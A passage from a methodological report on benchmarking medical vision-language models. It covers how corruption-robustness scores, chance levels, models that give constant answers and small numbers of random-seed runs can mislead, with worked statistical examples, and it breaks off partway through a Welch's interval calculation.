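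Relative scores can mislead even with a better baseline. In the MedMNIST-C results of Di Salvo and colleagues, the image classifier VGG16 lost an average of 14.6 points of balanced accuracy, while the baseline, AlexNet, lost 15.8. The ratio of these averages is 92%, which would make VGG16 the steadier model, but its published relative score is 114%, which suggests the opposite. The published score is an average of separate ratios for each corruption, and corruptions that barely affected AlexNet could produce very large ratios.

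Imam and colleagues also varied how much of the blood cell training set they used to tune RobustMedCLIP.

| Share of training images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.36% | 31.23% | 15.1 points | 84.3 |
| 3% | 66.45% | 32.23% | 34.2 points | 83.0 |
| 7% | 73.30% | 44.83% | 28.5 points | 67.5 |
| 10% | 80.05% | 42.73% | 37.3 points | 70.1 |

The 1% version has the smallest drop, the 7% version has the best mCE, and the 10% version is the most accurate on clean images. Going from 7% to 10% raised accuracy on clean images by 6.8 points but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.1. The extra training may have made the model more fragile, or a different draw of training images might reverse the result. We can't tell, because these tables give one number per setting and no spread across runs.

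A second version of RobustMedCLIP, built on MedCLIP and a ResNet-50 encoder, scored 12.84% on clean cell images and 12.92% on corrupted ones after tuning on 1% of the images. Its accuracy did not drop, so if robustness were measured by the size of the drop, it would be more robust than any version in the table.

### Models that give one answer to every image

The retinal photographs have two classes, normal and abnormal. *Retinal image enhancement based on color dominance of image* (Priyadharsini and Jagadeesh Kannan, 2023) lists 134 healthy and 506 diseased images in the test set of the source collection, or 20.94% and 79.06%. BiomedCLIP scored exactly 20.94% on the clean images and under five of the seven corruptions, almost certainly because it labelled every image normal. CLIP and UniMed-CLIP stayed between 77.7% and 79.1%, so they probably labelled nearly every image abnormal. RobustMedCLIP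 scored 79.38% on clean images, which is 508 correct answers, two more than it would get by labelling every image abnormal.

This can happen because a zero-shot answer depends only on which class description is most similar to the image, as *Does Bigger Mean Better?* (2025) describes for BiomedCLIP. For example, a healthy eye might have a similarity of 0.31 to "normal" and 0.28 to "abnormal", and a diseased eye 0.30 and 0.29. The model would answer "normal" both times, although by a smaller margin for the diseased eye. BiomedCLIP's embeddings might therefore contain useful information about disease that its accuracy doesn't reflect. Moving the cut-off or rewording the class descriptions could make its answers reflect that information.

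BiomedCLIP's mCE on these images was 372.3, even though the corruptions hardly changed its answers. The score was this poor because the model almost always chose the rarer class. If 79% of the eyes had been healthy and both models had given the same constant answers, BiomedCLIP's mCE would have been about 26.

Imam and colleagues describe all the models as relatively resilient on retinal photographs and suggest that the anatomical context reduces the effect of distortions. For three of the five models, a simpler explanation is that they gave the same answer for every image. Imam and colleagues also call RobustMedCLIP's robustness on retinal photographs superior, but its mCE was 134.1 on MediMeta-C and 133.7 on MedMNIST-C, both worse than CLIP's 100.

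The same thing happened on other datasets. *Novel loss functions for ensemble-based medical image classification* lists 234 normal X-rays among the 624 in the chest X-ray test set, or 37.50%. CLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMed-CLIP all scored exactly 37.50% on the clean images.

For the breast calcifications, *Attention-guided erasing for enhanced transfer learning in breast abnormality classification* gives 197 benign and 129 malignant test images. UniMed-CLIP scored 39.57% on the clean images and under every corruption, the same score it would get by calling every image malignant. RobustMedCLIP classified 198 clean images correctly, one more than if it had called every image benign. It has the best mCE on this dataset, 68.2, but a program that always answered "benign" would get 68.6.

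On the breast ultrasound set of MedMNIST-C, UniMed-CLIP had the best mean corruption error (mCE) of the five models, 64.7, but it seems to have given the same answer for every image. Its accuracy was 73.08% on the clean images and under all seven corruptions. Yang and colleagues had merged normal and benign scans into one class, which is much larger than the malignant class, so UniMed-CLIP probably assigned every scan to the larger class and missed every cancer.

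Comparing a model with its own earlier version doesn't avoid the problem. Taori and colleagues define relative robustness as the change in accuracy on shifted data that a robustness method produces. RobustMedCLIP gained 34.5 points over BiomedCLIP, its starting point, on corrupted blood cells and 50.6 points on corrupted retinal photographs. The second gain is larger, but the model could have got it just by switching its usual answer from "normal" to "abnormal".

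### Correcting for chance

The most direct correction is to subtract the chance level c before computing the share retained:

(a₂ − c) / (a₁ − c)

Without the correction for chance, RobustMedCLIP kept 83% of its accuracy on chest X-rays, 71% on OCT and 53% on blood cells. With it, the figures are 54%, 54% and 38%. The apparent advantage on chest X-rays over OCT came from the higher chance level for chest X-rays.

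The formula only works for models well above chance. For CLIP on blood cells, it gives 111% if the chance level c is 12.5% (guessing uniformly) and 63% if c is 19.48% (always predicting the most common class). Neither figure means much. In the second case, CLIP is below chance on both the clean and the corrupted images, so the formula divides one negative number by another.

For generative models, the chance level has to include what they can guess from the question alone. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measures this by removing the image. It defines visual gain as accuracy with a clean image minus accuracy with no image, and divides the drop in accuracy under corruption by this gain. A result of 100% means the corrupted image was no more useful than no image.

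Nine general-purpose models were tested in this way on two sets of non-medical questions. The visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench, which mostly tests perception, but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, which needs more reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points and an average loss of −6.8% of that gain, the best result of the nine. The negative loss means that it scored about half a point higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, a difference of roughly three questions out of 532. It ranked sixth by mCE. When the visual gain is small, dividing by it makes a few chance answers look like robustness.

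Di Salvo and colleagues used balanced accuracy because the classes in MedMNIST vary so much in size. It also makes constant answers easier to spot. With two classes, any constant answer scores 50%, so BiomedCLIP would have scored about 50% on the retinal photographs instead of 20.94%. But a model that stays at 50% under every corruption still has a drop of zero. AUROC would show whether BiomedCLIP tends to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones, but a clinic would still have to choose a cut-off.

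A model's answers can also change while its score stays the same. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that mild corruption can raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. They therefore track the images that a model originally got right separately from those it got wrong. A model that guesses afresh among eight classes each time would score 12.5% on both clean and corrupted images, but would get only 1.6% of the images right both times. This check can detect random guessing, but not a model that gives the same answer for every image, because its answers don't change under corruption.

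The simplest safeguard is to publish how often the model predicted each class, which would have revealed the constant answers on retinal photographs. It also makes sense to report a drop in performance only for models that clearly beat chance on clean images. Whether a model clearly beats chance depends on the size of the test set and the spread of results across runs.

### A small loss or a high score

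"Robust" can mean that a model loses little under a shift or that it still does well. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured both. They defined corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer on a corrupted image, measured it with mean corruption error (mCE), and added relative mCE to measure how much performance drops under corruption. The two measures gave opposite results when ResNet-50 was compared with AlexNet, an older classifier. ResNet-50 had a better mCE, at 76.7 compared with 100, but its relative mCE suggested that it was less robust.

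Taori and colleagues prefer the first meaning. They compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%, and call the first more robust although it is less accurate under the shift. This makes sense for studying what a training method does, since otherwise any general improvement would count as robustness. A small loss also helps a hospital that has only seen a model's results on clean images, because those results are then closer to how the model will perform in practice.

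A method can increase a model's effective robustness without making the model more useful. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images. On similar-looking video frames, these models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the original models. Taori and colleagues therefore consider a method useful only if it improves both effective robustness and accuracy under the shift.

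A clinical user mainly needs a high score under the shift, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whether or not the model would have been right on a cleaner image. But the score should reflect the images that the clinic produces, and a benchmark average gives every corruption and severity level the same weight, regardless of how often each occurs in the clinic.

Suppose a laboratory has blood cell images of which 10% have impulse noise like that in MediMeta-C and the rest are clean. RobustMedCLIP would classify about 74% of them correctly, far more than its benchmark average of 42.7%. A hypothetical steadier model that scores 60% on clean images and 58% on noisy ones would classify about 60% correctly. The steadier model would be more accurate only if more than about a third of the images were noisy. If staff can recognize noisy images and retake them, the case for RobustMedCLIP is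 stronger.

For this decision, the user also needs to know how many diseased patients the model misses and how many healthy ones it flags. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, since a model can score 73% on breast scans without finding a single cancer. The test should also include images from the user's own equipment. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak guide to robustness on new, unmodified photographs.

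## What a random seed changes, and how widely results spread

Two runs of the same method can score quite differently, depending on what changes between them. Studies of vision-language models can involve at least seven kinds of random choice.

| Random choice | What varies | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support set | Which labelled images the model adapts on | Few-shot adaptation |
| Initial weights | The starting values of the parts that training tunes | Training |
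| Data order | Which images share a batch, and when each batch comes up | Training |
| Augmentation and dropout | Random crops and flips of the images, and random switching-off of parts of the network | Training |
| Search for settings | Which learning rates and similar settings the researchers try | Before the final training |
| Answer sampling | Which word a generative model picks next | Testing, at a temperature above zero |
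| Test perturbation | The exact pattern of noise, or the order of the images | Robustness tests |

One seed may control all of these or only one, so readers cannot tell what varied between runs from a mean over three seeds alone.

### Models with nothing to train

Frozen zero-shot classification uses fixed weights and class descriptions, so the same image gets the same answer whatever the seed, apart from tiny rounding differences. Kang and colleagues therefore report no ± for unadapted BiomedCLIP.

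If a paper reports a ± for a frozen model, the variation must come from something other than training. Wahab and colleagues averaged their capsule endoscopy results over five sets of class descriptions, and Gambetti and colleagues gave the spread across 13 models. Variation can also come from a robustness test that adds new random noise to the images on each run.

An interval can also describe uncertainty about the patients. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four generative models could tell two kinds of brain tumor apart on MRI scans from 90 patients. On one type of scan, GPT-5.4 was right 72.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 62.2% to 81.1%. The interval was computed by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the patients many times with replacement and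 recalculating the accuracy, so it describes how much the result depends on these particular patients. It would be almost as wide if the model gave identical answers on every run.

### Twenty support sets per dataset

Earlier benchmarks for adapting medical models usually report three runs, each with a new support set and new training randomness. Kang and colleagues separated these two sources of variation. They drew support sets from 30% of the images in each of the 11 datasets and tested on the other 70%. For each support set size, from 1 to 16 images per class, they adapted every method on the same 20 support sets.

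Each method with random training was run three times on each support set, and the three scores were averaged into one result. With 20 support sets per dataset and size, that makes 60 runs for each combination, or 3,300 in total for each such method. Averaging three runs leaves a third of the training variance in each result, so the spread across the 20 results still includes some training randomness. The published tables give only this spread, so they don't show how much the training seeds contributed.

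The choice of support images can matter more than the choice of method. Across 20 support sets from the COVID-19 dataset, which contains chest X-rays in four classes, CoOp's accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 74.4%. On the same sets, accuracy varied by 30.5 points for vMFCoOp, a newer prompt-learning method, and by 17.3 points for BiomedCoOp. BiomedCLIP scored 66.46% on this dataset without any adaptation, so CoOp was about 8 points above that baseline with its best support set and more than 32 points below it with its worst.

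A mean doesn't show how low results fall on unlucky draws, so Kang and colleagues also report the average of the four lowest results out of 20 (the worst fifth). The table shows the mean and this average for some of the 13 adaptation methods they tested, with one labelled image per class. TAMP mixes the average embedding of the support images with the text embedding of the class, CLAP trains a classifier that starts from the text embeddings, and PARA is Kang and colleagues' own method.

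| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across support sets | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, unadapted | 54.35% | – | 54.35% |
| Tip-Adapter | 55.12% | 0.60 | 54.27% |
| PARA | 58.70% | 3.30 | 53.78% |
| TAMP | 54.53% | 0.72 | 53.52% |
| BiomedCoOp | 56.89% | 5.12 | 49.08% |
| CoOp | 50.12% | 6.95 | 40.12% |
| CLAP | 47.74% | 9.41 | 34.31% |

BiomedCoOp beats TAMP by 2.4 points on the mean but trails it by 4.4 points over the worst fifth. The second comparison matters to a clinic that labels one image per class, because the clinic gets a single support set and can't tell whether that set is lucky without labelling many more images.

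None of the 13 adapted models matched unadapted BiomedCLIP over the worst fifth. Three did better than BiomedCLIP with two images per class, six with four, and all 13 with eight. On average over these datasets, adaptation with fewer than about eight images per class therefore risked worse results than using BiomedCLIP unadapted.

That conclusion depends on the metric. On a set of knee X-rays, the unadapted BiomedCLIP had an accuracy of 39.80%, higher than any adaptation method's worst-fifth accuracy averaged over the five support-set sizes. On macro-F1, BiomedCLIP scored 19.04%, below PARA's worst-fifth score of 26.35%. An unadapted model can look like the safe choice on accuracy partly because it favors common classes.

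The worst-fifth score contains less new information than it seems to, because it can be estimated from the mean and standard deviation. If results follow a bell curve, the worst fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. This rule gives 53.52% for TAMP, which matches the published figure, and 49.7% for BiomedCoOp, where the published figure is 49.08%. The score is still convenient because it gives readers the risk as an accuracy, without any calculation. Each method has its own worst four support sets on each dataset, so the score doesn't represent a single unlucky occasion. Someone who adapted a model to all 11 datasets would be very unlikely to draw badly on every one.

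### Why some methods vary less

A small spread can mean that a method barely changed the model. Tip-Adapter and TAMP, the steadiest methods with one image per class, both averaged within a point of unadapted BiomedCLIP. TAMP can't estimate how much images of the same class differ from a single image, so it probably relied almost entirely on the text. With two images per class, its mean rose to 56.47%, but its standard deviation rose from 0.72 to 6.70 and its worst fifth fell to 46.41%.

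For most of the other methods, the spread shrinks as the support set grows, since one unusual image has less effect among 16. CoOp's standard deviation fell from 6.95 with one image per class to 2.50 with 16. Tip-Adapter's rose from 0.60 to 1.42, presumably because a larger support set lets its predictions differ more from the frozen model's.

PARA limits the spread on purpose. It computes one set of class scores from the frozen model, z⁰, and another from a model adapted on the support set, zˢ. After putting both on the same scale, it combines them:

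z = z⁰ + η(zˢ − z⁰)

The step η lies between 0 and 0.9, and is larger when the support images of a class are similar to each other but differ from the text description. Since z⁰ is the same for every support set, mixing it in reduces the effect of an unlucky draw. When Kang and colleagues used the adapted scores alone, the standard deviation, averaged over all support-set sizes, rose from 3.06 to 4.84. The worst fifth fell from 62.41% to 57.75%, while the mean fell by only 2 points.

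The mixture is more stable, but it performs worse than the adapted scores alone when the frozen model is poor. On colon tissue images, unadapted BiomedCLIP scored 30.43%, while the adapted scores alone reached 75.28% and the mixture reached 66.96%. Comparing the methods by their spread alone would miss this difference.

### Different meanings of "three seeds"

Three studies from 2026 each report results over three seeds, but the seeds changed different things.

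Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, modified LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose generative model, to process images with less computation. They trained it with seeds 1, 2 and 3 on 665,000 examples and tested it on general benchmarks, not medical ones. The seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, but because of a coding mistake it didn't affect how the training data was shuffled, so all three runs used the same batches in the same order.

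Liu and Wu disclose this and give a one-line fix. The three runs scored 85.67%, 85.49% and 85.46% on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Liu and Wu describe the standard deviations across runs as a lower bound on the full variation. That is correct on average, since shuffling the data would add variation, but a standard deviation computed from only three runs can be too high or too low by chance.

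Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) used *MVC-Bench* to study calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The benchmark covers retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, and most of its models learn prompts from 16 images per class. For the seed test, they kept the data splits, preprocessing and training settings fixed. The seed therefore mainly changed the training itself, so the results give little evidence about the effect of choosing different patients.

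The effect of the random seed on expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, varied tenfold between models. On retinal images, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.25 points for BiomedCLIP, 0.49 for a version of CLIP and 2.49 for MedCLIP. MedCLIP's average calibration error on familiar retinal data was 6.69%, so the standard deviation was more than a third of the average.

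Khoramfar and colleagues did no training in their brain tumor study. They set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the answers, and used the seed to shuffle the MRI slices before showing them to the model. They then counted the patients for whom the model's answer differed from its answer with the slices in their natural order. The table shows this flip rate for scans taken after an injection of contrast agent.

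| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 1998 | Seed 2026 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.1% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 19.3% | 21.6% | 19.3% | 20.1% |

The paper's main results use only seed 42, which makes Gemini look more than three times as stable as GPT-5.4. With either of the other two seeds, GPT-5.4 looks more stable, and averaged across all three seeds the models are almost equal. Gemini changed its answer for three of the 90 patients with one seed's shuffle and for 13 with another's.

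Some of the flips may come from the model rather than the shuffling, because commercial models can give different answers to an identical request even at a temperature of zero. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking twice with the slices in their natural order, then subtract that rate from the flip rates measured with shuffling.

### How much each source contributes

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the size of these effects in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, before vision-language models became common in medical imaging. They studied five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds each, and held the others fixed. They also ran the same training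 200 times with every seed fixed, to measure the variation caused by the hardware and software alone.

Resampling the data caused the most variance in results. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, half the variance still means 71% of the standard deviation. Repeating the search for training settings caused about as much variance, on average, as changing the initial weights, yet few papers repeat that search.

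Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible between runs. If every run uses the same data split, averaging more runs doesn't remove the error that split causes. Both their study and that of Kang and colleagues found that the choice of data matters a lot, but they measured different parts of its effect. Bouthillier and colleagues resampled both the training and the test images, while Kang and colleagues changed only the support set and kept the test images fixed.

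Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tested how far the choice of seed could move a result when many seeds are tried. The study trained a small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The variation remained when training was longer, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over 500 runs.

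The extreme seeds that Picard calls "black swans" are about as extreme as a bell curve predicts. The range over 10,000 draws from a bell curve averages 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.8 points here, and the observed range was 1.82 points. The same calculation gives a typical range of only 0.4 points over three runs. Trying many seeds and reporting the best one is therefore a greater danger than freak seeds. Researchers can do this unintentionally, since each small change to a method during development is also a new draw.

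Picard ran 50 seeds on ImageNet with larger, pretrained networks. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points and the range about half a point. This probably understates the effect of the seed, because all runs of a given network shared the same pretrained weights except in the last layer. The spreads published for nearly all adapted vision-language models have the same limitation. Almost nobody retrains CLIP or BiomedCLIP from scratch with several seeds, so these spreads leave out random variation from the original training.

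CoOp's 40-point range on COVID-19 is far larger than these figures. A range over 20 draws is typically 3.7 standard deviations, so CoOp's standard deviation on COVID-19 was probably around 11 points, nearly 50 times that on CIFAR-10. Picard's network had 50,000 training images, while a support set for four classes contains 4 to 64.

### Training seeds and answer seeds

Randomness can affect a generative model's results both when the model is adapted and when it answers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) measured the two effects separately for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was adapted on 10 labelled images to find objects and draw boxes around them. The method trains a soft prompt of one to three tokens and keeps the model's weights frozen. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well the model finds the right objects and places the boxes, on a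 scale from 0 to 100.

| Images | Three training seeds | Same trained prompt, three answer seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lacrosse players | 24.10, 11.02, 13.24 | 24.10, 23.99, 23.99 |
| Infrared camera images | 16.55, 16.96, 7.00 | 16.55, 16.13, 16.56 |
| Wood defects | 10.97, 12.37, 9.42 | 10.97, 11.00, 11.00 |

On eight datasets, the standard deviation across training seeds was between 12% and 43% of the mean score, but it was at most 5% across the seeds used to generate answers. Repeating only the answer generation, without retraining, would have made the reported spread very small and missed nearly all of the variation.

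The main results used seed 42, which averages 14.0 on these eight datasets, while the other two seeds average 9.8 and 10.2. The model scores 10.0 with no soft prompt, so most of the soft prompt's apparent benefit on these datasets came from one seed. Part of the difference may also come from a problem with one result, since the same trained prompt scores 28.80 on a plant dataset in the table of training seeds but between 12 and 13 in the table of answer seeds.

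The paper also compares soft prompts with low-rank updates that train 174.6 million parameters. On six of the eight datasets, scores varied less across training seeds with low-rank updates than with soft prompts. The paper reports that soft prompts had 7.9 times the standard deviation on average, but the infrared dataset, with a ratio of 36.9, accounts for much of that, and the median ratio is 3.6. On the infrared images, the low-rank updates scored a steady 5.0, worse than the unadapted model's 9.3.

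The ninth dataset, which contains dental X-rays, is the only medical one in this comparison. The soft prompts scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.01 on it. This tiny spread is not evidence of reliability, because the method failed every time.

### Does the spread grow under a shift?

Two training runs with different seeds can score the same on images like the training data but differ on other kinds of images. Training corrects a model's answers only on the training data, where many sets of weights do equally well, and the seed influences which set a run produces. Training doesn't ensure that these sets give the same answers on other kinds of images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification.

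Across 50 copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but more than 2 points on heavily pixelated ones. Models for diabetic eye disease also differed more from each other on photographs from a camera type missing from their training data.

The best-known medical example, the Camelyon17 dataset, gives less clear evidence. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to detect tumors in lymph node tissue from three hospitals, then tested them on tissue from two others. Over ten seeds, accuracy averaged 93.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points on tissue from the training hospitals, 84.9% with 3.1 points at one new hospital, and 70.3% with 6.4 points at the other. Accuracy already varied between runs on tissue from the training hospitals, and the spread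 grew at only one of the two new hospitals. They had used the hospital with the smaller spread to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which may have reduced the spread there.

Some growth in the spread is to be expected even if no run is really better than another. Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, found that networks trained with different seeds on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet would have almost the same accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind. Their test scores differ mostly because each run gets different individual images wrong. If runs get image i right with probability pᵢ, independently for each image, the standard deviation of accuracy over N images is

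√(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

A shift that makes more images doubtful moves the probabilities towards one half and so increases the spread. But the standard deviation given by the formula is at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.4 points for the 14,814 test images of the COVID-19 dataset. CoOp's 40-point range on that dataset must therefore reflect real differences between the adapted models. The large spread on Camelyon17, which has tens of thousands of test images, can't come from this effect either. But this effect could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.1 points on the breast ultrasound set, which has 546 test images.

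Kang and colleagues provide newer evidence for vision-language models with a base-to-novel test, although they varied the support set as well as the training seed. Over ten datasets, the spread for six of the seven adapted methods was 1.5 to 2 times as large on new classes as on the classes used for adaptation. On the skin dataset, the worst fifth of results with ProGrad, a prompt-learning method, was 4 points below the mean for the adaptation classes and 33 points below it for the new classes.

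PARA was the exception, with a standard deviation of 2.59 points on familiar classes and 0.26 on new ones. On new classes it uses the frozen image encoder and only slightly adjusted text embeddings, so its predictions hardly depend on the support set. Its accuracy on new classes was 80.32%, almost the same as the 79.91% of unadapted BiomedCLIP.

A method can also fail and still have a spread of zero. On the new classes of the retinal OCT dataset, CoOp and ProGrad both scored 85.29%, on average and on the worst fifth of support sets. Two different methods are unlikely to reach the same score with every support set unless they assign every image to the same class. In that case, one of the new classes would make up 85.29% of the images.

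Rankings of methods can also be unstable under a shift. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven calibration methods on familiar data and again on data from other sources. They measured agreement between the rankings with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The correlation averaged −0.06 over 30 comparisons, none of which showed significant agreement.

They attribute the change in ranking to the domain shift, but run-to-run variation probably contributed. With one version of CLIP on retinal images, plain prompt learning had a calibration error of 4.44%, and a method designed to improve calibration had 4.45%. The calibration error of a closely related version of CLIP varied by 0.49 points between seeds, so the order of those two methods could easily change without any shift. Ranking the methods twice on the same familiar data, with different seeds, would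 show how much agreement to expect when there is no shift.

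## What a mean and standard deviation over three runs can show

Suppose a model adapted under three random seeds scores 70.0, 71.2 and 72.4. A paper would probably report this as 71.2 ± 1.2, where 1.2 is the sample standard deviation:

s = √[ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is the score of run i, x̄ is the mean and n is the number of runs. The squared differences from the mean add up to 2.88. Dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives 1.2.

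### What the ± can mean

The same three scores could also be reported with a different number after the ±. The population standard deviation, which divides by n instead of n − 1, is 0.98. The standard error of the mean, s/√n, is 0.69, and the half-width of a 95% confidence interval is 2.98.

A reader has the opposite problem, because the table shows "± 1.2" and the caption may not explain it. For three runs, the possibilities are:

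| If the 1.2 is | Sample standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 0.48 | ± 1.20 |
| The sample standard deviation | 1.20 | ± 2.98 |
| The population standard deviation | 1.47 | ± 3.65 |
| The standard error | 2.08 | ± 5.16 |

"Standard deviation" in a caption can refer to either of two formulas. By default, NumPy divides the sum of squared deviations by n and PyTorch divides it by n − 1, so two papers can report figures 22% apart for the same three scores. With 20 runs, the difference would be under 3%. Dividing by n − 1 is right here because the three runs are a sample of all the runs that other seeds would have produced.

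Averages over several datasets allow even more readings. Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, adapted CLIP to seven sets of non-medical images with three seeds each. One version averaged 80.08% with 16 labelled images per class. Their scores for the individual datasets allow three different calculations of its spread:

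- Average the seven datasets within each seed, then take the standard deviation of the three averages. This gives about 0.2 points if the datasets vary independently of each other.
- Take the standard deviation for each dataset, then average the seven. This gives 0.5 points. Kang and colleagues used this method for their 11 medical datasets.
- Pool all 21 scores and take one standard deviation. This gives about 19 points, because the model scored 40% on aircraft and 96% on flowers.

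Only the standard deviation across seeds describes how much the 80.08% would change with new seeds. The standard deviation across datasets mostly measures how much harder aircraft are to classify than flowers. Tonoy and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and they left the ± off the average rows of one table for that reason.

### Intervals from three runs

The calculations below assume that the runs are independent and that their scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the standard interval for a mean based on a small number of runs:

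x̄ ± t · s/√n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, it is close to 1.96 when there are many runs, but 4.30 for three runs, because s is then a poor estimate of the true standard deviation. Since 4.30/√3 = 2.48, the interval is the mean ± 2.48 standard deviations. For the three scores above, it runs from 68.2 to 74.2. An interval calculated with 1.96 instead would contain the true mean only 81% of the time.

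The uncertainty in s can be calculated too. If σ is the true standard deviation, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs there are two degrees of freedom, and the probability that this quantity exceeds x is simply e^(−x/2). The middle 95% of its values therefore lie between 0.051 and 7.38. Solving 2s²/σ² for σ at those two limits gives

0.52s ≤ σ ≤ 6.3s

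An observed standard deviation of 1.2 is thus compatible with a true value between 0.6 and 7.5. The table shows how both intervals shrink with more runs.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean, in observed standard deviations | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 8.98 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | ± 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | ± 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
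| 20 | ± 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval for the mean, and adding two more runs after that narrows it much less. Krishnamachari recommends ten seeds as a practical minimum.

Under the same assumptions, a fourth run has only a 52% chance of falling within the reported range of 71.2 ± 1.2. The usual figure of 68% applies when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly.

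Three runs also provide little evidence of whether the scores are normally distributed. No score can lie more than 1.15 sample standard deviations from the mean of the three, so a failed run never looks like an outlier by that measure. Tonoy and colleagues tested four sizes of their method on aircraft, with four labelled images per class. Three sizes had standard deviations between 0.49 and 0.71 points, while the fourth scored 15.65 ± 7.92. Two runs near 20% and one near 6.5% would produce those figures. If that is what happened, no run scored close to 15.65%, and the three separate scores would have been more informative than their mean.

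### Overlapping bars and resampled runs

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their ± ranges overlap. This isn't a statistical test, because the answer depends on what the ± means and on how many runs there were.

Suppose two models have the same standard deviation s and n runs each. The standard error of the difference between their means is s√(2/n). With three runs each, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only if the means are more than 2.27s apart. Bars of one standard deviation already separate at 2s, so they can be clear of each other without a significant difference. With ten runs each, a gap of 0.94s is enough, even though the bars then overlap by about half. If the bars show standard errors, three-run bars separate at a gap of only 1.15s, for which the p-value is about 0.23. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were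 equally good.)

Krishnamachari generally recommends rank tests, which use only the order of the scores and don't assume a normal distribution. With three runs per model, though, these tests can't reach the usual 5% level. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of one model beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Reaching 5% would require assuming a distribution for the scores, such as a normal one, and three runs are too few to check that assumption.

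Bootstrapping the runs doesn't avoid the problem either. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the means of the redrawn scores, and with three scores there are only 27 equally likely draws. One contains the lowest score three times, and another contains the highest three times. Each has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at either end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest.

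For the example scores, this interval runs from 70.0 to 72.4, less than half the width of the t interval. It contains the true mean unless all three scores are above the mean or all three are below it. For a symmetric distribution, this happens a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured this effect for the difference between two methods. In simulations with two runs per method and a large spread between runs, 95% bootstrap intervals that resampled both runs and test images contained the true difference 73% to 84% of the time at realistic settings. They recommend Welch's interval, a t interval for two groups with unequal spreads, for three or fewer runs.

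### Two comparisons with three runs each

*Medical Image Understanding with Pretrained Vision Language Models* (Qin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) adapts GLIP to medical images. GLIP was trained on everyday photographs and text, and it draws boxes around whatever a written prompt names. For skin lesions, the paper compares prompts containing only the class names with hand-written prompts that could add properties such as shape, color and location. After 100-shot fine-tuning with three seeds, average precision (on a scale from 0 to 100) was 58.0 ± 1.08 with the hand-written prompts and 55.9 ± 1.67 with the class names alone.

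Welch's interval takes three steps, with A for the hand-written prompts and B for the class names:

1. The standard error of the difference is √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B) = √(1.08²/3 + 1.67²/3) = 1.15.
2. The degrees of freedom are (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ] = 3.4, for which the 95% multiplier is 2.97.
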